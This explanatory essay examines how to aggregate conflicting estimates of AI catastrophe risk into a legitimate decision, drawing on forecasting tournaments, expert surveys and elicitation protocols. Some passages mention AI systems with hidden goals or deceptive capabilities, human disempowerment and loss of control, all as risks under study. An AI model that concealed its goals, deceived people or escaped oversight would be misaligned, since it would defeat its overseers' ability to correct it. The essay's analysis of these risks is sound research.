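# How to turn conflicting estimates of AI risk into a legitimate collective decision

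## The decision and the kinds of disagreement about it

In debates about AI risk, "advanced AI" usually means systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work, and "superintelligence" commonly means systems that far surpass them. Several companies are trying to build both. Researchers, executives and governments disagree about whether they should, and how fast, because some expect such systems to cause a catastrophe and others expect them to prevent one. Nobody can opt out of the result, whether it is a catastrophe caused by somebody else's AI or a pandemic that a better AI might have stopped. The decision is therefore a problem of social choice, the field between economics and philosophy that studies how a group gets from many opinions to one decision. The field's central concept is aggregation, which means using a rule to combine many people's estimates, preferences or votes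 into one.

### Proceeding, slowing and pausing

Developers can carry on at full speed, slow down, or stop for a time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues for slowing down. He calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits of AI and partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. He has a fairly short delay in mind. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, he thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

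In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a very small risk requires many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, negotiate an international deal during the pause, and resume only if the talks failed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as the biology model AlphaFold. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that when Hendrycks proposed this at a New York conference in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that enforcement would require a surveillance state.

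Pausing AI development has risks of its own. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes the choice as one "between different risky trajectories". He points out that without superintelligence, 170,000 people will keep dying every day, and humanity will remain exposed to war, new bioweapons and other dangerous technologies yet to come. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments behind opinions on AI risk, has an entry for the hope that AI would deal with such threats and attributes it to five speakers.

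Whether the risk from advanced AI seems worth taking depends largely on what one thinks the alternative is. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the decision to a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Bostrom instead compares it to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The passenger who declines loses five minutes, while the patient who declines probably dies, so the choice of comparison already partly settles the question.

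The timing and length of a pause also matter. In the mathematical model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), if developers learn nothing during a pause and computing power stays constant, the pause only adds exposure, equal to its length multiplied by the hazard of the system they already have. If computing power keeps growing, the result depends on when the pause begins. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard during the pause and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins in month 12.8 breaks even, and a later one raises the total. The gain from the early pause depends on the assumption that hazard rises in proportion to the speed of development. If hazard rises faster than that, the rush to catch up could cancel the gain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),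 which argues for a halt, also treats duration as something for leaders to weigh, because five years might reduce the risk a great deal and still not be enough.

### Five advisers and a line at 10%

In a simple invented example, five advisers estimate the chance that proceeding with advanced AI causes a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their estimates are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. They all agree that pausing leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe from other causes, and that advanced AI would remove this risk.

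The total risk of proceeding is *p*, since advanced AI would remove the other dangers. The risk of pausing is 10%, so proceeding is safer only if *p* is below 10%. Three advisers put it below 10% and two put it above. To decide, the group needs a method for combining their estimates into a single *p*. The median is 5%, which favours proceeding, while the mean is about 23%, which favours pausing. The choice of method can therefore reverse the policy even when every adviser's estimate stays the same.

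The example is simpler than the real choice. It leaves out the option of slowing down and what happens when a pause ends, and it assumes an agreement about the other risks that no real group of advisers would reach so easily. Amodei would object more fundamentally to picturing AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. That is a fair objection to any single *p*, but the problem remains because five advisers can disagree just as widely about the risk of proceeding carefully.

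### Probability, odds and expected utility

An estimate of 5% in this setting is a degree of belief, not a frequency, because nobody can run the century a thousand times and count the catastrophes. Someone who says 5% is about as confident that the event will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, five of which are red.

Such a number mixes randomness with ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difference with a die. An observer has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. The roll is random, and the observer is also ignorant of what is on the hidden faces. Lohn argues that ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes, because there is no history of repeated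 events to learn from. That probably helps to explain why, in one study he cites, a "concerned" group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or something comparably final) was 250 times that of a group of sceptics.

Odds express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 1:4. Differences near certainty are easier to see in odds than in percentages. For example, going from 90% to 99% raises the odds elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1.

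| Adviser's estimate of *p* | As odds | Course with the lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | Proceed |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | Proceed |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | Proceed |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | Pause |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | Pause |

Choosing between options requires knowing how good or bad their outcomes are, as well as how probable. The standard way to combine the two is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe has value 0 and ordinary life without one has value 1, pausing has an expected utility of 0.9. Proceeding has an expected utility of 1 − *p* if life with safe AI is no better than life now, so the two options are equal when *p* is 10%. The line in the example therefore depends on assumptions about value, namely that all catastrophes are equally bad and that nothing else about the outcomes matters. Economists use the same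 kind of reasoning on a larger scale. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs faster economic growth against the possibility of human extinction and asks under what conditions a society should continue or stop.

### What people disagree about

**Probabilities.** Two advisers may want the same things and disagree only about the facts. One puts the risk at 5% and would proceed, while the other puts it at 20% and would pause. Evidence such as a reliable test of whether an AI system has hidden goals could in principle bring their estimates closer.

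**How good or bad the outcomes are.** Suppose the advisers agree that *p* = 20%, but one believes safe AI would make life twice as good as it is now. On the scale above, proceeding is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, against 0.9 for pausing, and the threshold below which this adviser favors proceeding rises from 10% to 55%. Another adviser thinks a catastrophe caused by AI would be ten times as bad as one from other causes, because survivors of a pandemic could rebuild and survivors of a hostile AI could not. That adviser's threshold falls to 1%.

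The highest acceptable risk can vary widely with the size of the expected benefit. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. By that calculation, even the adviser who puts the risk at 90% should proceed. If the medicine would add only 20 years, the limit falls to one third.

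The calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. Häggström illustrates the difference with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Including 10^16 possible future people, a figure he takes from Bostrom's earlier work, raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives. (Counting future people does not automatically favour a pause, since a bad enough war or pandemic would also prevent them from living.) In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that he cares about future generations, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out, and that most people's preferences differ a good deal from the prudent concern with well-being that it assumes. Bostrom had set the impersonal view aside for later work, and in the online discussion of *Optimal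 Timing for Superintelligence* he said that he would endorse the person-affecting view only as one possible component of the whole truth.

**How much risk is tolerable.** People can agree about the probabilities and the outcomes and still disagree about whether to proceed. Suppose two advisers both accept *p* = 5%. One compares it with 10% and proceeds. The other holds that nobody may impose more than a 2% risk of catastrophe on people who have not agreed to it, whatever the alternative. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says his own might be as high as 0.02. That number is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how much a person wants the answers. If 2% is a fixed ceiling in the example,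 the adviser at 5% switches to pausing, and a three-to-two majority for proceeding becomes a three-to-two majority against.

In the example, pausing also breaks a ceiling of this kind, because it leaves a 10% risk. A defender of the ceiling has to say that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one, which many people believe and many economists would reject. Häggström raises a separate problem, that limiting the risk from each new model release does not limit the total risk. If each release carries a 2% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe passes one half at the 35th release.

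Someone who calls AI "too dangerous" may mean any of these things. It is worth finding out which, because a better forecast can help the advisers who disagree about *p* but not two people who disagree about what we owe future generations.

### Legitimacy, capture and the best-informed person

Suppose the group adopts a rule that leads it to proceed. The advisers at 20% and 90% believe this is a terrible mistake. The decision is legitimate if they still have reason to accept it because of how the group made it. Legitimacy in this sense differs from being right. Häggström recalls that the physicists of the Manhattan Project went ahead with the first nuclear test in 1945 while some doubt remained about whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists correctly judged that it would not, but the people whose lives they risked had no part in the judgement.

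Asking each person for consent, as a doctor asks a patient, does not scale. Häggström observes that no large project will ever go ahead if every person on Earth can veto it, but that without this veto some people bear the risk without having consented. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", and in his later essay for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

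A procedure can also lose its claim to acceptance through capture, which happens when a participant or small faction moves the result further toward its own view than its share of the participants warrants. Under the rule "pause if any adviser's estimate is above 10%", the adviser at 90% can decide the matter alone, despite being only one of five members. The opposite rule, "proceed if any estimate is below 10%", gives the same power to the adviser at 0.1%. Capture in this sense is broader than regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

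Leaving the decision to the best-informed person is hard to justify for AI risk, because the candidates dispute one another's credentials. In medicine or engineering it is often sensible, because a record of past cases shows whose judgement to trust. Amodei has written, in a passage quoted by Häggström, that people who do not build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily neat theoretical stories turn out wrong. Häggström answers that if laboratory experience refutes the case for alarm, Amodei owes the public the reasoning. The people who build AI also disagree among themselves. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* reports the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The same article reports Donald Trump's view that the only guardrail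 AI needs is a strong and smart president. Lifland would rather give governments the power to block dangerous models than trust companies to weigh the public risks and benefits of their own activities.

The group would have to choose its best-informed member, and people tend to choose an expert whose conclusion they already share. Even an undisputed expert would only be an expert on *p*. Knowing the most about neural networks doesn't give someone special authority to decide how much future generations count or what risk a stranger should have to bear.

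The group still has several tasks, roughly in this order. It has to obtain estimates from people with relevant knowledge, combine them if it can, and choose a course based on those estimates and its members' values. It has to decide who takes part, since someone else had to appoint the five advisers. Then it has to protect the result against capture and make it binding on companies and states that would have chosen differently.

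## How far AI risk estimates diverge, and whose record is better

Real forecasters disagree even more than the five invented advisers do. The advisers' highest estimate is 900 times their lowest. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even with the most extreme tenth of the answers excluded.

People who quote estimates of AI risk often compare answers to different questions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable, but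 added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A 10% estimate that also counts a permanent loss of control, and sets no time limit, is a much weaker claim.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade one another. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

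The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, which the institute later merged into mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's forecasts and arguments and could revise their own. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same definition as in the advisers' example. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at about 2%, and the median AI expert at about 12%. Since the advisers' threshold is a 10% chance, using the experts' median would mean pausing, while using the superforecasters' would mean proceeding. For extinction, the medians were about 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

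These medians leave out most of the disagreement. When everyone's extinction estimates are ranked together, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the forecaster at the 5th percentile gave about one in a million and the forecaster at the 95th gave 37%. The two groups' medians differ only by a factor of eight, so most of that range must come from disagreement within the groups. An AI expert's estimate could easily be further from another AI expert's than from the typical superforecaster's.

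Months of argument hardly changed anyone's estimate. People who learn that an equally good judge reached a very different estimate should normally move towards it, but each side had a reason to doubt the other's judgment. A superforecaster could suspect that people study AI risk because they already worry about it, and an expert could doubt that a good record on elections and oil prices carries over to a technology with no precedent.

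### Panels and surveys since 2022

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts, so even a perfect way of reconciling the experts would leave a good deal of uncertainty.

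Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe, again with the 10% threshold, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates as 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years in the rapid one.

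The experts were describing two possible worlds, not two policies, so the difference of eight percentage points by 2100 should not be read as the risk added by choosing faster progress. Progress might be slow because governments had agreed on a pause, because researchers had reached the technology's limits, or because a war had destroyed the chip factories, and the remaining risk would hardly be the same in each case. The institute claims only to have partly identified the extra risk from rapid progress.

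The panel's answers also complicate the advisers' example, which separates the risk from AI from a 10% risk from everything else. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share drops to roughly 30%. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the risks that don't involve AI substantial in their own right.

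The superforecasters were the most pessimistic group about smaller disasters. The institute asked for the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can therefore still expect serious accidents, but believe governments will react to them in time. In their written explanations, the panellists disagreed about whether such accidents would lead to protective measures before a tenth of humanity had died.

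In the following wave, from 16 June to 7 July, the institute turned to benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. These ten extra years are a long way from the 1,400 in Bostrom's calculation. With a gain of only ten years, his limit on the acceptable risk would fall from about 97% to 20%. (This is a rough comparison, since many people alive today will not live to see the gains of 2100.)

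AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much larger population: researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. It invited 19,874 of them to its latest round, collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a response rate of 10% and 1,580 usable respondents. Their median estimate of the probability that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, and a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more.

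With a response rate of 10%, the results could be biased in more than one direction. AI Impacts thinks that its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 round because he found the questions slanted towards doom. Answers also varied with the wording. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in that round gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

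The highest estimates come from people who work on AI risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25%, the mean 34%, and the range 5% to 95%. Nine people put it at 70% or more. Respondents had different events in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

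| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dead within five years) by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
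| Expert panel, May–June 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dead within five years) by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |

The summit's organisers acknowledged that their respondents were a self-selected group, likely to include many people who had already decided to devote their careers to the danger. Self-selection can push an average even higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% when AI researchers were asked a similar question in 2023.

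When membership in a group depends on already being worried about AI, the group's average risk estimate partly reflects who joined. Recruiting more worried people would raise the average without any new evidence. The worried groups may still be right, just as people who study a volcano may fear it more than their neighbours do because they know more about it.

### Whose forecasts came true

One way to choose between these groups is to compare their track records. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that AI progress surprised almost everyone, the superforecasters most of all. The percentages below are the probabilities that participants had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

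| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On climate technology, the participants expected too much progress rather than too little, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups expected far too much. Experts predicted more change than superforecasters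 in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

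Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over relying on individuals. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. A median helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It can't correct an error that most people share, and most participants had underestimated AI.

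The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters were also more worried about AI. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, which covered the past three years, and compared the groups' estimates of the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

More recent results on AI show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For instance, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed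 $100 billion in July. Todd is on the expert panel and was scoring some of his own forecasts, including a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He thinks AI had already done so by September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate the result.

The superforecasters earned their name over much shorter periods than the ones at issue here. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But 2100 is more than 70 years away, and forecasters who are wrong about a catastrophe will not get the feedback that taught them to predict elections.

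### What the two sides disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 participants, half concerned about AI and half sceptical, to discuss the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed from 250-fold, the ratio Lohn cites, to about 170-fold.

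According to *Why They Disagree*, the project's participants differed in their forecasts and their models of cause and effect more than in their morals. The paper reaches a similar result in its own analysis of what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the guests' statements into conclusions and premises. They paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and looked for the premises on which each pair first diverged.

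Of these root disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Present facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could keep a bad one under control. Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves, and expects the first failure to leave no survivors who could learn from it.

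The 11% calls for caution because podcast guests are not a representative sample of any particular group, and speakers often leave their values unstated. According to the paper, its method also reconstructs unstated premises, but it relies on language models to do so. More importantly, whether AI might destroy humanity is mostly a factual question, so it would be surprising if values dominated the answers. Values could still lead LeCun and Yampolskiy to disagree about how much risk to accept.

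Researchers can test some of the disputed causal claims by measuring how fast AI systems improve and whether safety methods keep pace, and by observing how governments respond to the first serious accidents. Other claims are much harder to test, above all the claim that the first major loss of control would be irreversible, which could be confirmed only if that catastrophe happened.

### No group can claim to decide alone

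The five advisers' society would go ahead if it used the 2022 superforecasters' median estimate of 2%, and stop if it used the AI experts' 12%. Choosing whom to trust therefore comes close to choosing the policy, and the forecasting record is too thin to justify choosing either group.

The best argument for favouring the experts is that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress in particular. If their low estimates of risk rest on an expectation of slow progress, as they may, they ought to revise them upwards. The revision could be large, since the median estimate for 2100 among experts on the 2026 panel was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. This is a reason to ask the superforecasters again, but it doesn't show that the experts are right about what powerful AI would do, because predicting the speed of a technology is a different skill from predicting its harm. Allotting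 authority by accuracy about speed would also give a large share of it to the heads of the AI companies, who have the most money at stake.

The tournament's participants clearly beat the educated public on questions whose answers are now known, which is a good reason to consult such people about *p*. Their median forecast also did well, which is a reason to consult many of them, although nobody can yet show that this holds for forecasts that reach to 2100.

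The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and experts put it at 9%. Developers and governments will have to make many of their decisions about advanced AI before these questions resolve.

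## Obtaining estimates from experts by a fixed protocol

If no group's record is good enough for it to decide alone, it is sensible to ask many people, and their answers will depend partly on how one asks. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources on threats to civilisation or human survival. They found that 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They recommend wider use of structured elicitation, in which experts give numerical judgements under a fixed protocol.

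A fixed protocol can keep the most eminent expert from setting the group's estimate, and it can reveal that two experts have been answering different questions, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model differ mainly in how they treat disagreement. In Delphi, the experts see how far apart their estimates are and may revise them. In IDEA, they also discuss their estimates, and the organisers average the final ones. Cooke's model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

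### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same briefing and questions, and the experts reply separately with numbers and written reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymized summary of the replies, including the reasons behind unusually high or low ones, and everyone answers again. The rounds continue until the estimates settle or the planned rounds are finished.

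If the five advisers took part, the one who estimated 90% would learn that the median was 5% and would read the case for 0.1%. The others would read the case for 90% without knowing whether a Nobel laureate or a student had written it. Some disagreement disappears at this stage because the advisers had been estimating different things. For instance, an adviser who had counted a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe could notice that the definition requires deaths and lower the estimate.

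All this is slow and expensive. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), three rounds typically take three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The risk assessment of five nuclear power plants that the US regulator published in 1990 took several hundred experts and several years.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified Delphi that works well for people who meet online. The experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then look at one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. They don't have to agree, and each makes a second estimate in private. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

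For each quantity, the facilitator asks four things:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

One adviser might give 1% as the lowest plausible value, 30% as the highest, 5% as a best guess, and 80% as their confidence that the range contains the true value. The confidence figure is necessary because people mean different things by "plausible". Two experts who give the same range hold quite different views if one is 50% sure of it and the other is 95% sure, and the organisers can only compare those views if they know how sure each expert is.

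In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried out the protocol on one step of a cyberattack. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help, given that it would succeed 25% of the time without one. The experts considered five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty, assuming for each that it was the hardest one the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half to revise it.

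The discussion seems to have corrected at least one outlier. On the easiest puzzle, an expert who first answered 75% changed the answer to 30%, close to everyone else's. But on the fourth puzzle, answers within each group became more similar after discussion, while the difference between the groups grew.

| Fourth puzzle | First estimates | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
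| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The gap between the two groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than a self-contained puzzle. Five people are too few to prove it, but an expert might well have given a different final estimate if placed in the other group. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the agreed estimate is right.

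### Cooke's classical model

The decision scientist Roger Cooke proposed testing experts before relying on them. Along with the real questions, each expert answers test questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a low figure, a median and a high figure. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low figure, a 50% chance of falling below the median and a 95% chance of falling below the high figure.

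With 20 test questions, the ideal result is 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in these four bands. The calibration score measures how well an expert's result fits that pattern. For each band, let *s* be the share of true answers that fell into it and *p* the expected share. The organisers add up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bands and multiply the sum by twice the number of questions. They then use a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance. A score near 1 means the result fits the ideal pattern closely, and a score near 0 means a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely do this badly.

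If experts were scored on calibration alone, they could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The information score corrects for this by measuring how concentrated an expert's answers are, compared with an even spread over all the values that anyone might consider. Ranges centred within that span score roughly 1 if they cover about 24% of it and roughly 2 if they cover about 8%. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores. Organisers usually give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a set minimum.

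Suppose two of the five advisers, the one at 5% and the one at 20%, take a test with 20 questions.

| | Adviser at 5% | Adviser at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Share of the weight | 82% | 18% |

The second adviser's ranges were much narrower, but six of the 20 true answers fell outside them, instead of the expected two. A simple average of the two estimates is 12.5%, which is above the 10% line and favours pausing. With Cooke's weights, the average is about 7.7%, which favours proceeding. If the advisers had swapped test results, the weighted average would have been about 17%.

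Calibration usually matters far more than information because the calibration score can be close to zero. If six true answers fell below an adviser's low figures, six above the high figures and four in each of the middle bands, the adviser's calibration score would be about one in a million, and no realistic information score could make up for that.

Beard and colleagues report that several studies found weighting experts by their test performance more accurate than simple averaging. They also point out that this method suits existential risk badly, because nobody can test how well an expert predicts events that have never happened. Organisers could instead ask about AI milestones in the next year or two, but so far there is no sign that people who predict these well are also right about catastrophe. The choice of test questions could also decide the outcome. In the 2022 tournament, questions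 on AI progress would probably have favoured the AI experts, while questions on climate technology would probably have favoured the superforecasters, whose median estimate of the risk was much lower.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest Delphi study of AI risks, which ran from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons given for them, which were anonymous.

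Each expert assessed only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

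The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no additional measures were taken.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
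| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

With practical measures, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

The two studies define a catastrophe very differently, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the expert panel's much lower 10% by 2100 in the rapid scenario. Saeri and colleagues counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy, so a single financial crash could qualify without killing anyone. The definition in the advisers' example requires about 800 million deaths. Earlier forecasting studies with a threshold of that size produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35%. The 21.5% therefore can't be used as *p* in a decision about proceeding, even though it is above the 10% line.

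Adding the 18 percentages together does not show that disaster is nearly certain, because many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone design a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study also did not collect estimates of the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

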